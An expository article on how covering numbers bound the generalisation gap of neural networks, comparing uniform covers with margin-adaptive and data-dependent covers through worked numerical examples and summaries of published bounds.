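# Uniform and instance-dependent covering numbers in neural-network generalisation bounds

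## What is a covering number, and how does it bound the error on new data?

A covering number is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain a set. It can measure the size of an infinite set. For example, a line one metre long has infinitely many points, but ten intervals of radius five centimetres cover it. In machine learning, covering numbers appear in guarantees about how well a trained model, such as a neural network, will do on data outside its training sample. Most textbook guarantees use a uniform cover, whose balls all have the same radius, so the hardest part of the problem determines the size of the whole cover. Instance-dependent methods start from the particular data set or trained model. They can give much smaller covering numbers, but they usually require extra assumptions.

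In supervised learning, a learner receives n labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the name of the object in them. The standard theory assumes that these examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A loss function scores each prediction, here from 0 (right) to 1 (as wrong as possible). A model's training loss is its average loss on the n examples, and its test loss is its average loss on new draws from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. We can compute the training loss but not the test loss, because the test loss depends on the unknown distribution. A theorem that bounds the gap therefore gives an upper limit on the test loss, which is the training loss plus the bound.

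The bounds below hold for every distribution, even though a sample can miss whole regions of the possible inputs. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, explain why with a coffee drinker who never buys coffee for less than one euro. A model fitted to the drinker's sample, which contains no cheap coffee, may rate cheap coffee inaccurately, but this adds almost nothing to its expected error on new data because the drinker will hardly ever buy any. The argument fails if the new data come from a different distribution.

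Without such a theorem, a low training loss is weak evidence that a network will do well on new data. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained a version of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They first replaced the labels with random ones, and the network still fitted its training sample. No model can predict random labels better than chance, so the network's error on new pictures is about 0.9, and so is the gap between that error and its training error.

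### From one function to many

Take a single function f that someone chose before looking at the sample. Its losses on the n examples are independent numbers between 0 and 1, and their mean is the test loss. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its mean: the probability of a deviation larger than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Set this probability equal to a small number η and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − η,

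|gap of f| ≤ √( log(2/η) / (2n) ),

where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set of handwritten digits, and η = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.0066. It shrinks like √(1/n), so halving it takes four times as many examples.

This does not apply to a trained network. Training picks the network because its losses on this very sample are low, so they are no longer a fair sample of its losses on new data. The solution is to bound the gap simultaneously for every function the learning method could return, a set called the function class.

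Suppose first that the class has N functions. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, a fact known as the union bound. So the chance that any of the N functions has a gap larger than t is at most 2N·exp(−2nt²), and solving for t again gives, with probability at least 1 − η and for all N functions together,

|gap| ≤ √( (log N + log(2/η)) / (2n) ).

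The bound depends on the number of functions only through its logarithm. With the same n and η, a million functions give 0.013, and 10¹⁰⁰ functions give 0.044. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, state the same fact as a sample size. On the order of (log M + log(1/η))/t² examples are enough to estimate the averages of M functions to within t.

A bound for the whole class also limits how much worse the function with the lowest training loss can do on new data than the best function in the class. Let g be the largest absolute gap between training and test loss in the class. The function with the lowest training loss has a test loss at most g above its training loss. That training loss is no higher than the best function's training loss, which is at most g above the best function's test loss. So the selected function's test loss is at most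 2g above the best function's. But g also covers functions that no training run would return, and much of the later work on these bounds is an attempt to exclude them.

### Covering an infinite class

The weights of a network are real numbers, so a class of networks is infinite and a bound that depends on log N is useless as it stands. Two networks whose weights differ only in the ninth decimal place make nearly the same predictions, so they should have nearly the same generalisation gap. Covering arguments use this similarity to bound the gap for the whole class.

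Define the distance between two functions as the largest difference between their outputs over all inputs. The covering number N(ε) of the class is then the smallest number of balls of radius ε that contain every function in it. Choose such a cover, and let c be the centre of a ball that contains f. Assume that the loss changes by at most L times the change in the output. The test losses of f and c then differ by at most Lε, because their outputs differ by at most ε on every input. The same goes for their training losses. Hence

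|gap of f| ≤ |gap of c| + 2Lε.

There are only N(ε) centres, and they do not depend on the sample, so the union bound applies to them. With probability at least 1 − η, every function in the class satisfies

|gap| ≤ 2Lε + √( (log N(ε) + log(2/η)) / (2n) ).

This is the single-scale covering bound, which Petersen and Zech prove in full with slightly different constants. Definitions differ on whether the centres must belong to the class, but this matters little, because a ball with an outside centre fits inside a ball of twice the radius around any class member it contains.

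Increasing the radius ε reduces one term of the bound because fewer balls are needed, but increases the other because each centre is a worse approximation of the functions in its ball. Petersen and Zech take ε = 1/√n so that the approximation term shrinks at the same rate as the rest of the bound.

### Ten dimensions and a thousand

Suppose a vector of d parameters in the unit ball specifies each function in a class, and moving this vector by ε changes every output by at most ε. An ε-cover of the ball then gives an ε-cover of the class.

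The unit ball in d dimensions can be covered by at most (3/ε)^d balls of radius ε, for ε up to 1. Rigollet and Hütter give the standard proof in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023). We choose points in the unit ball one at a time, each more than ε away from all the earlier ones, until no such point is left. Every point of the unit ball is then within ε of a chosen point, so the balls of radius ε around the chosen points cover it. The balls of radius ε/2 around the chosen points are disjoint and lie inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Comparing volumes, there are at most ((1 + ε/2)/(ε/2))^d = (2/ε + 1)^d of them, which is no more than (3/ε)^d because ε ≤ 1.

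Comparing volumes also shows that the estimate is not far off. A ball of radius ε has ε^d times the volume of the unit ball, so any cover needs at least (1/ε)^d balls. The number of balls therefore grows exponentially in d, however the centres are placed. At ε = 0.1, the upper estimate is about 6 × 10¹⁴ balls for d = 10 and a number with 1,478 digits for d = 1000.

Taking the logarithm makes these counts manageable, since log N(ε) is at most d·log(3/ε). For n = 60,000, η = 0.01 and L = 1, the bound is as follows.

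| Radius ε | log N, d = 10 | Bound on the gap, d = 10 | log N, d = 1000 | Bound on the gap, d = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 | 0.218 | 3,401 | 0.368 |
| 0.01 | 57 | 0.043 | 5,704 | 0.238 |
| 0.001 | 80 | 0.029 | 8,006 | 0.260 |
| 0.0001 | 103 | 0.030 | 10,309 | 0.293 |

In ten dimensions, the best radius is about 0.0008, and the bound guarantees that the test loss is within three percentage points of the training loss. In a thousand dimensions, the best radius is about 0.01 and the guarantee is 24 points, which is still informative, but not very much so for a digit classifier that makes one error in a hundred. Past roughly 24,000 dimensions, no radius brings the bound below 1, so the bound is vacuous for a loss that always lies between 0 and 1.

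The bound is worse for real networks than in this example, because moving the weights by ε can move the outputs by far more than ε. For networks with bounded weights, Petersen and Zech derive a covering number that gains a factor for each layer. The resulting bound grows roughly like √(W·log(Wn)/n) for a network of W weights and fixed depth. A network that takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with one hidden layer of 100 units, a single output and every weight between −1 and 1, has 78,601 parameters. For a loss that cannot exceed 1, their formula puts the gap below about 11, which is true but useless. Petersen and Zech note that such an upper bound does not prove that learning is impossible.

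### Margins

The Lipschitz step in the derivation does not apply directly to the natural loss for classification, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. An arbitrarily small change in a network's output can flip the label, so no finite L bounds the resulting change in loss.

The usual repair is the margin, which is how far a classifier's score for a point is from changing the predicted label. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and a single score f(x), the margin is y·f(x). It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. With more labels, it is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others. Pick a threshold γ and replace the zero-one loss with a ramp: a loss of 1 when the margin is zero or below, 0 when the margin is γ or more, and a straight line in between. The ramp has slope 1/γ, so L = 1/γ. It is never smaller than the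 zero-one loss, and on the training sample its average is at most the share of points with margin below γ. For two labels the covering bound becomes

test error ≤ (share of training points with margin below γ) + 2ε/γ + √( (log N(ε) + log(2/η)) / (2n) ),

for a γ chosen in advance.

So the radius has to shrink along with the margin. In the thousand-dimensional example, lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the best radius from about 0.01 to about 0.0008 and raises the covering part of the bound from 0.238 to 0.278. The increase is small because ε appears inside a logarithm. In theorems that use the covering number itself instead of its logarithm, a small margin increases the bound much more.

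### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Covering numbers are one of several ways to measure a function class, and two others recur throughout the literature.

The VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, applies to functions with two possible outputs. It is the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Indicator functions of intervals on a line have VC dimension 2: they can label two points in all four ways, but for three points no interval contains the outer two and misses the middle one. Half-spaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. The number of parameters is no reliable guide, because the functions that output 1 where sin(wx) is at least 0 have a single parameter w and infinite VC dimension. For a class of VC dimension k, Petersen and Zech give the bound

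|gap| ≤ √( 2k·log(en/k) / n ) + √( log(1/η) / (2n) ),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm. With the same n and η as before, this is 0.063 for k = 10 and 0.42 for k = 1000. Sharper arguments remove the logarithm that multiplies k, and Alon and colleagues describe the resulting rate, of order √((k + log(1/η))/n), as the best possible in the worst case.

The VC dimension k of a class of two-valued functions bounds its covering numbers. If the distance between two functions is the fraction of n given points on which they disagree, a lemma of Haussler's shows that (C/ε)^k functions are enough for a cover of radius ε, where C is a constant and the bound does not depend on n. For functions with real-valued outputs, the counterpart of the VC dimension is the fat-shattering dimension. It is the largest number of points at which functions in the class can pass above and below chosen thresholds,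 in every combination, by at least half of a set width. Alon and colleagues proved in October 2026 that the fat-shattering dimension allows the same sample size as in the two-output case, but with an additional error equal to the full width.

The VC bound fails for networks because a class that can fit every labelling of the n training points has VC dimension at least n, and at k = n the first term of the bound is already √2. Bartlett and colleagues point out that counting labellings alone cannot distinguish such a class from the set of all functions.

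Rademacher complexity depends on the sample. Draw a random sign, +1 or −1, for each of the n training inputs, and find the function in the class whose outputs match the signs best, in the sense of the largest average product of output and sign. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this best match over many draws of the signs. For outputs of ±1 it is close to 0 when the class has a single function, and equal to 1 when the class can reproduce every pattern of signs. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved that in two-label classification, with probability at least 1 − η,

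test error ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + √( log(1/η) / (2n) ),

where the complexity also averages over draws of the sample. (Their own definition is twice as large, and they halve it in the theorem.) One sample is enough to estimate it closely, so it belongs with what Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2017), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification*, call data-dependent bounds, which a learner can evaluate on the training examples. The difficulty is computational. Finding the best match means solving an optimisation problem over the whole class, which is hard for the classes of practical interest.

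Covering numbers also bound the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in a class can match random signs on n data points. For one fixed function with outputs between −1 and 1, the average product of outputs and signs is typically of order 1/√n. For the best of N such functions, the expected average is at most √(2·log N/n). Replacing a function in the class with the nearest centre of an ε-cover changes the average by at most ε, so the Rademacher complexity is at most ε + √(2·log N(ε)/n), where N(ε) is the number of centres. One refinement combines covers at many radii instead of using one, and another, localisation, restricts the class to functions whose error or variance is small.

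### Covering the data and covering the functions

All the covers so far consist of functions. Some theorems about neural networks cover the data instead. The two kinds are easy to confuse because they use the same definition.

A cover of the data is like a set of coins laid over red and blue dots on a sheet of paper, one colour for each label, until no dot is visible. The covering number is the number of coins needed. Here the dots are inputs, and distance is ordinary distance in input space. In *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) use covering numbers to decide how many neurons a network needs. They pass two classes of points, with every point of one at least δ away from every point of the other, through two layers of neurons with random weights, and ask how wide the layers must be for a flat surface to divide the classes afterwards.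 In their theorem for general sets, the required width of the first layer grows with the logarithm of the product of the two classes' covering numbers. The second layer must be wider. For a finite set of points, its required width grows like a power of the number of points in one class. The theorem does not compare training loss with test loss.

The graph of a function can be thickened into a band that reaches ε above and ε below the curve. The functions whose graphs stay inside this band form a ball of radius ε. The covering number is the smallest number of bands needed so that every function training could produce lies inside at least one band. It appears under the square root in the bound on the generalisation gap, so a smaller covering number gives a tighter bound.

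A function cover can also depend on the training data. Bartlett and colleagues evaluate every network in their class on the n training inputs and cover the resulting tables of outputs. Two networks are close if they give similar outputs on these inputs, however much they differ elsewhere. The balls in the cover still contain networks, and the sample only determines the distance between them.

Much of the confusion comes from the letter d, because the formula (3/ε)^d is used for covers of both the data and the functions. For the digit network above, d is at most 784 in a cover of the data, one dimension for each pixel, and less if the images occupy only a lower-dimensional part of that space. In a cover of the functions built from their weights, d is 78,601. Doubling the width of the hidden layer would roughly double d for the functions but leave d for the data unchanged.

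## Why does a uniform cover need a radius set by the smallest margin?

If each ball in a cover of the red and blue points must carry a single label, no ball can contain both colours. Two points in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so if the closest red and blue points are δ apart, any radius below δ/2 keeps every ball to one colour, wherever the centres lie. Larger balls can also work if they are placed carefully, but then the radius alone doesn't guarantee a single colour. A uniform cover has only one radius, so the closest red and blue points determine it for the whole data set.

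A small margin can greatly increase the number of balls in the cover. If the closest opposite points in the ten-dimensional unit ball are 0.2 apart, balls of radius just under 0.1 are small enough, and the estimate (3/ε)^d gives at most about 6 × 10¹⁴ of them. If one blue point then moves to within 0.02 of a red one, the radius falls to 0.01 and the estimate rises to 6 × 10²⁴, an increase by a factor of ten billion. For classes that fill a d-dimensional region, the count grows like (1/δ)^d. If the classes touch, for instance because the data contain the same picture under two labels, no radius works.

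### The radius for a random network

Dirksen and colleagues' theorem for general sets, on separating two classes with random neurons, needs an even smaller radius. It covers each class with balls of radius cδ²/λ, where λ is the range of the neurons' biases and c is an unspecified constant.

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, adds its bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the bias is drawn uniformly between −λ and λ. Each neuron therefore splits the input space along a random hyperplane and outputs 0 on one side. Without the bias, every hyperplane would pass through the origin, and none could separate two points on the same ray from the origin.

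If a red centre and a blue centre are δ apart, a neuron's weighted sums for them typically differ by about δ. The neuron's cut falls between them only if its bias, which has a range of length 2λ, lands in that gap. The chance is of order δ/λ, or a per cent or two for δ = 0.1 and λ = 2. In a layer of m neurons, about mδ/λ output 0 for the red centre and a value of order δ/√m for the blue one, since the layer scales its outputs by √(2/m).

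To separate this red centre from all the blue ones, add up the outputs of the neurons that give 0 for it, each with weight 1/√m. The red centre then scores 0, and every blue centre scores at least about

(mδ/λ) × (1/√m) × (δ/√m) = δ²/λ.

The vector of these weights has length at most 1, so the score is also a distance. A hyperplane halfway between the two classes therefore has a margin of order δ²/λ on each side.

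The argument so far covers only the centres. Dirksen and colleagues extend it to the rest of each ball by proving that the layer roughly preserves distances between nearby points, so a point at distance r from the red centre lands about r from the centre's image. The point stays on the right side of the surface if r is well below δ²/λ but may cross if r is larger, which is why the theorem needs the smaller radius. Looking for neurons that separate whole balls would not help, because a random cut is much less likely to separate two whole balls than to separate their centres.

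For δ = 0.1 and λ = 2, and ignoring c, the radius is 0.005, a tenth of δ/2. In ten dimensions, that means up to ten billion times as many balls. This has little effect on the width of the first layer, because the logarithm of the count rises only from about 41 to 64 for each class. The separation has a much larger effect, because the same condition multiplies the logarithm by (λ/δ)⁸, which is 2.6 × 10¹⁰ here. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the width scales, but not for choosing the width of an actual layer. Dirksen and colleagues describe the uniform radius as right for the few outliers near the boundary but inefficient for most of the data. Their mutual covering addresses this by allowing larger balls further from the other class.

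### Preserving every training label

Covers of the function class have a similar problem. Suppose that a network f labels every training point correctly with smallest margin γ, and that we replace f by the centre of the ball that contains it, whose scores differ from f's by at most the radius ε. With two labels and a single score, the centre gives every training point the same label as f if ε is below γ. If ε is larger, the label of the point with the smallest margin may change. A cover that preserves every training label must therefore have a radius below the smallest margin, however large the other margins are. With more than two labels, the radius must be below γ/2, because the score of the correct label can fall by ε while another label's score rises by ε.

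The distance between red and blue points limits their margins. Let K be the largest change in the score per unit of distance between inputs. If a red and a blue point are δ apart and f gives each of them a margin of at least γ, their scores differ by at least 2γ, so K is at least 2γ/δ. When the two points are close together, either f is steep or at least one of the margins is small. An input with margin γ must also move by at least γ/K before its predicted label changes. Bartlett and colleagues saw this effect on CIFAR-10, where random noise of a fixed size changed the predicted label for 5.86% of the 100 pictures with the smallest margins and for 0.04% of pictures with large margins.

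The effect of a smaller radius on log N(ε) depends on how the cover is built. For the class with a thousand parameters, log N(ε) is at most 1000·log(3/ε), and reducing the radius from 1 to 0.001 multiplies this bound by about seven. Other covers limit the size of the weights instead of counting them. Their log N(ε) does not grow in proportion to the number of weights, but it grows like 1/ε², so the same reduction in radius multiplies it by a million. The margin therefore matters much more in bounds of this type.

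### The spectrally normalised margin bound

The best known of these bounds, published by Bartlett and colleagues in 2017, uses the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The network applies nonlinear steps between the matrices, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The ReLU never increases distances, so the product of the spectral norms limits how steep the whole network can be.

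With probability at least 1 − η, the theorem gives, for every network and every γ > 0,

test error ≤ (share of training points with margin at most γ) + Õ( B·R·log(m) / (γ√n) + √(log(1/η)/n) ).

B is the root mean square length of the inputs, m is the largest dimension of any layer, and Õ hides constants and further logarithms. R is the spectral complexity,

R = (s₁ × s₂ × … ) × ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

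where sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i. The number bᵢ measures how far the layer is from a reference matrix chosen in advance: it adds up, over the units of the layer, the length of the difference between the unit's weights and the reference weights. The number of weights does not appear outside the logarithms.

The proof covers the networks one layer at a time. For each layer, it covers the set of all outputs the layer can produce on the training inputs. By Maurey's lemma, each of these outputs is close to an average of a few items from a fixed, finite list. The number of items the average needs for accuracy ε grows like (b·B√n/ε)², where b is the limit on the layer's weights. The number of possible averages then bounds the layer's covering number.

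To cover a whole network, start with a cover of the first layer's outputs. For each of its centres, use the centre's outputs as inputs to the second layer and cover the results, and so on through the network. The size of the whole cover is the product of the sizes at each layer, so the logarithms add up. If the inputs to layer i are off by e and the cover of layer i adds an error of εᵢ, the outputs are off by at most sᵢ·e + εᵢ, where sᵢ is the layer's spectral norm. An error made in the first layer is thus multiplied by all the later spectral norms, so that layer needs a finer cover. A late layer may need a larger cover because the earlier layers may have stretched its inputs. Together, these effects multiply each layer's log count by the squares of all the other layers' spectral norms, and the final log N(ε) contains the product of all the squares. Ten layers of spectral norm 2 contribute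 a factor of about a million to log N(ε), and about a thousand to the bound.

The margin γ enters through the ramp loss, which has slope 1/γ, so a cover that fixes the loss to within ε must fix the margins to within εγ. Because log N(ε) grows like the inverse square of the radius, it increases by a factor of 1/γ². The bound depends on the square root of log N(ε), so it grows like 1/γ. A cover at a single radius would give a bound that shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Dudley's entropy integral, which combines covers at many radii, improves this to 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor.

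Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the Rademacher complexity is at least proportional to r for the class of all ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r. A better proof cannot remove the product for this class, so an improvement has to come from a smaller class.

Bartlett and colleagues compared distributions of margins and did not report the numerical value of the bound. Before normalisation, the margins of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 looked similar whether the labels were true or random. After they divided each margin by the spectral complexity and the size of the data, the network trained on random labels had clearly smaller margins. The margins on MNIST, an easier task, were much larger than those on CIFAR-10. The product of the spectral norms also kept growing during training after the generalisation gap had levelled off, and dividing it by the margins removed this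 growth. These results are evidence that the bound follows the difficulty of the task, but they do not establish how far the bound is from the actual error.

### Using a larger margin and accepting some errors

This theorem holds for all γ simultaneously, so we can choose γ after training, and it need not depend on the smallest margin. Points with margins at or below γ count as errors.

Suppose a bound's complexity term is 0.02/γ, ignoring the small term that depends on η. A network fits all its training points, with a smallest margin just above 0.01 and the following distribution of margins.

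| γ | Training points with margin at most γ | Complexity term 0.02/γ | Bound on the test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.21 |

At γ = 0.01, no point counts as an error, but the bound is 2.0 and therefore vacuous. At γ = 1, the bound is 0.07, even though one correctly labelled point in twenty counts as an error. Moving the worst point closer to the boundary would not change the last four rows.

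The smallest margin determines the radius only if the argument allows no margin errors. The theorem by Dirksen and colleagues allows none, because it guarantees separation of every point in the two classes.

Insisting on no margin errors can give a better bound. For half-spaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary, the known bounds on the test error shrink like 1/(γ²n) instead of 1/(γ√n), up to logarithms, if no training point has a margin below γ. In the example, this roughly squares the complexity term. For a smallest margin of 0.01, the term rises from 2 to 4, but for a smallest margin of 0.1, it falls from 0.2 to 0.04. David McAllester found a bound in 2003 that interpolates between these cases. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) contains the first bound with an asymptotically tight trade-off between the margin, the share of training points with that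 margin, the failure probability and the sample size. It applies to half-spaces, not to deep networks.

### Breiman's dilemma

A better distribution of margins lowers the bound but may not lower the test error. Leo Breiman showed this in 1999 for boosting, which combines many simple classifiers into one. His algorithm, arc-gv, produced larger margins than the standard AdaBoost algorithm across the whole training set but made more errors on new data.

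Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They normalised the margins by dividing them by an estimate of the product of spectral norms, and used a bound that fixes the share q of margin errors and lets the margin vary from network to network along the training run. Let γ_q be the smallest value such that at least a fraction q of the training points have normalised margins at or below it. The test error is then at most q + C/γ_q plus small terms, where C depends on the function class.

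Zhu and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10 after randomly permuting 10% of the labels. One network had 50 channels per layer and 92,610 parameters. Its test error started to rise after about ten passes through the data, while its training error kept falling towards zero. The small margins grew throughout, but the large margins grew only until about the tenth pass and then shrank. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the network losing some confidence on easy images in order to fit the hard ones. The share of images with a normalised margin below 9.8 therefore followed the test error, and its minimum was a good point to stop training. The share with very small margins followed the training error, so the smallest margins were the least informative part of the distribution.

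With 400 channels and 5.8 million parameters, the network overfitted in much the same way, but all the training margins grew together and gave no sign of the overfitting. The number of parameters alone does not predict when this happens. The 400-channel network was too flexible for CIFAR-10, but its margins were informative on CIFAR-100, which has images in 100 categories. ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, was too flexible for CIFAR-100 but not for Mini-ImageNet, a harder dataset.

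None of this contradicts the theorem, because C/γ_q is only an upper limit on the error, and if C is large the limit can fall while the error rises. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to the complexity of the class, which they had treated as a constant that was not too large. Their normalisation was also very loose at first. For networks of 100 to 900 channels, a fast estimate of the product of spectral norms gave values of around 10¹⁷ to 10²¹, where a more accurate method gave about 10³. The accurate estimate may let the margins predict test error for a wider range of networks, but the prediction still failed for large enough networks.

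### Low-rank weights

More recent bounds reduce the complexity term by using the structure of trained weights. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A 700 × 700 matrix has 490,000 entries, but if its rank is 10, about 14,000 numbers are enough to describe it. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, tends to produce approximately low-rank matrices in deep networks.

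*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) proves a bound that benefits from this. For a network with low-rank weight matrices, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows like width × rank × depth², up to logarithms. Counting parameters gives width² × depth², which is 70 times larger at width 700 and rank 10.

Real weight matrices are only approximately of low rank, so the proof splits each of them in two. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along different directions. The part with singular values above a threshold has low rank, so counting its parameters gives a small cover. The remainder can have full rank, but its entries are small, so the proof uses a norm-based cover for it. Ledent and colleagues choose the threshold to balance the sizes of the two covers. The logarithm of the combined covering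 number then grows like (1/ε)^(2p/(p+2)), up to logarithmic factors. The number p lies between 0 and 2 and controls how strictly the bound measures low rank, with p = 0 corresponding to the exact rank.

Reducing γ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the complexity term by 100 in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues. In the rank-sparse bound, the factor is (1/γ)^(p/(p+2)), which is about 4.6 for p = 1, and for p = 0 the margin appears only in logarithms. The same exponent applies to the product of spectral norms. However, the rank-sparse bound also depends on the width outside logarithms, whereas the earlier bound depends on it only inside logarithms and through its norms. Since the theorem holds for all values of p simultaneously, p can be chosen separately for each layer after training. On CIFAR-10, the best value was often 0 for the convolutional layers and moderate for the others.

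Ledent and colleagues did not use the smallest margin in their experiments. On MNIST, they took the largest γ for which at most 10% of the training points counted as errors. On CIFAR-10, they chose γ so that it lowered accuracy by one percentage point. As the networks became wider, their bounds grew more slowly than the older ones. This fits the generalisation gap better, since the gap stayed roughly constant on MNIST. But these comparisons leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they can be used to rank the bounds but not to guarantee an error rate for any network. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for large networks without aggressive optimisation.

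Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, had already used low rank in a different way. Instead of covering the layers, their proof applies a chain rule to the Gaussian complexity, which is like the Rademacher complexity but with Gaussian numbers in place of random signs. The resulting bound has fewer logarithms, but it keeps the full product of spectral norms and contains a constant raised to the power of the depth. Ledent and colleagues put this constant at 11 or more, so the factor is at least 1,331 for three layers. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that a more careful analysis could remove it.

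Both bounds still apply to a whole function class. Ledent and colleagues cover all the matrices that satisfy given limits on their singular values, combine the layers much as Bartlett and colleagues did, and then use a union bound over the possible limits. A trained network therefore gets the same guarantee as the worst network with similar norms and ranks. Other approaches use more information about the trained network, such as a separate margin for each example at each layer. The bound in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) can be exponentially tighter than a spectral-norm bound, because it keeps log(1 + x) terms that the spectral-norm bound replaces with x. For x = 1000, the term is 6.9 instead of 1000.

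## How does a cover adapt its radius to the decision boundary?

The mutual covering of Dirksen and colleagues covers two classes at once and gives each ball its own radius. The distance to the other class limits that radius, so only the balls near the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's output changes, have to be small.

### Two rules for the radius

Choose some centres for the red class and some for the blue class, and give each centre a radius, so that the red balls contain every red point and the blue balls contain every blue point. For a centre c, let dist(c) be the distance from c to the nearest centre of the other colour. Dirksen and colleagues' 2022 rule is

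radius ≤ dist(c)² / λ,

where λ is again the range of the neurons' biases. Apart from constants, the uniform cover of radius δ²/λ from the previous section also obeys this rule, but it uses the smallest permitted radius everywhere.

Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024), in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, allow larger balls:

radius ≤ C · dist(c) / √log(eR/dist(c)),

where C is an unspecified constant and R is the largest distance of any data point from the origin. The square root changes slowly. For R = 1, it is 1 at a distance of 1, about 2.4 at a distance of 0.01 and about 3.2 at a distance of 0.0001, so the radius is nearly proportional to the distance. At a distance of 0.01 with λ = 2, the squared rule allows a radius of 0.00005 and the newer rule about 0.004 (taking C = 1).

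The two rules differ because the networks use different neurons. The 2022 network uses ReLUs, so both the number of separating neurons and their outputs shrink with the distance, which explains the square in its rule. The 2024 network uses threshold neurons, which output 1 if their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so its analysis only has to count the neurons that separate two points. That number is roughly proportional to the distance between the points, both for two opposite centres and for a centre and a point in its own ball.

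A single random layer seems to need much smaller balls. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) uses the squared rule but replaces λ with 64R³d/δ². For R = 1, δ = 0.01 and d = 10, a ball at the boundary has a radius of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. The layer's width grows only with the logarithm of the number of balls, but the guaranteed margin after the layer shrinks exponentially with that number.

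### Counting balls on a line

Let the red class be the interval from −1 to −0.005 and the blue class the interval from 0.005 to 1, so that the gap δ is 0.01. Balls on a line are intervals, so if every ball has radius δ/4, each covers a length of 0.005. Each class has length 0.995 and therefore needs 199 balls.

Now suppose the radius is a quarter of the distance from the ball's centre to the other class, ignoring the logarithm in the 2024 rule. A blue ball whose centre is at distance u from the red class covers the points at distances from 0.75u to 1.25u, so the farthest point it covers is 5/3 times as far from the red class as the nearest. The blue points lie at distances from 0.01 to 1.005, a ratio of 100.5. Nine balls cover a ratio of (5/3)⁹ ≈ 99.2 and a tenth covers the rest, so ten balls per class are enough.

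| Gap δ | Balls per class, one radius | Balls per class, radius a quarter of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 199 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,999 | 14 |
| 0.0001 | 19,999 | 19 |

Reducing the gap by a factor of ten multiplies the uniform count by ten but adds only four or five balls to the adaptive count. The squared rule slows the growth less, since its count still grows like 1/δ. With λ = 2 and δ = 0.01, it needs about 99 balls per class, against 9,950 for a uniform radius of δ²/λ.

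(The definition measures the distance to the other class's centres, and the example measures it to the class itself. If the centres belong to the classes, the nearest centre is at least as far away as the nearest point, so the example also satisfies the rule for centres.)

### Balls in which neighbours share a label

Suppose a ball's centre is at distance D from the other class and its radius is D/4. Two points in the ball are at most D/2 apart, and every point of the other class is at least 3D/4 from both. Any two points in the ball are therefore closer to each other than to any point of the other class. The same is true for any radius below D/3, so D/4 is just a convenient choice. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, use a radius of D/3.1 and note that any divisor above 3 would work.

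This property is useful for nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new point the label of the closest stored example. Once the stored examples include one point from such a ball, the classifier labels every later point in the ball correctly. *Online nearest neighbor classification* (2023) defines a covering number based on sets of this kind and uses it as one term in a bound on the number of mistakes.

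Using a single radius also has a drawback in nearest-neighbour methods. *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors* (2014) gives an algorithm that keeps only training points at least γ apart, where γ is the smallest distance between points with different labels after scaling. These points still classify every training point correctly. Their number is at most ⌈1/γ⌉^(k+1), where k is the doubling dimension, a measure of how quickly the number of balls in a cover grows as their radius shrinks. In an example from *Guarantees on Nearest-Neighbor Condensation heuristics* (2019), a method called NET kept more than 90% of the training points, while the other algorithms kept 3%.

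### Counting balls in more dimensions

In d dimensions, a ball whose radius is proportional to dist covers a volume proportional to dist^d. A region at that distance from the other class therefore needs about 1/dist^d balls per unit of volume, and the whole class needs a number proportional to

∫ dist(x)^(−d) dx,

where the integral runs over the class. The uniform count grows like δ^(−d). Engineers face a similar problem when they divide a shape into cells that must be small in some places and may be large in others. For the plane, *Diamond-Kite Adaptive Quadrilateral Meshing* (2012) proves that one such method uses at most a constant factor more cells than the best possible mesh with cells of similar proportions.

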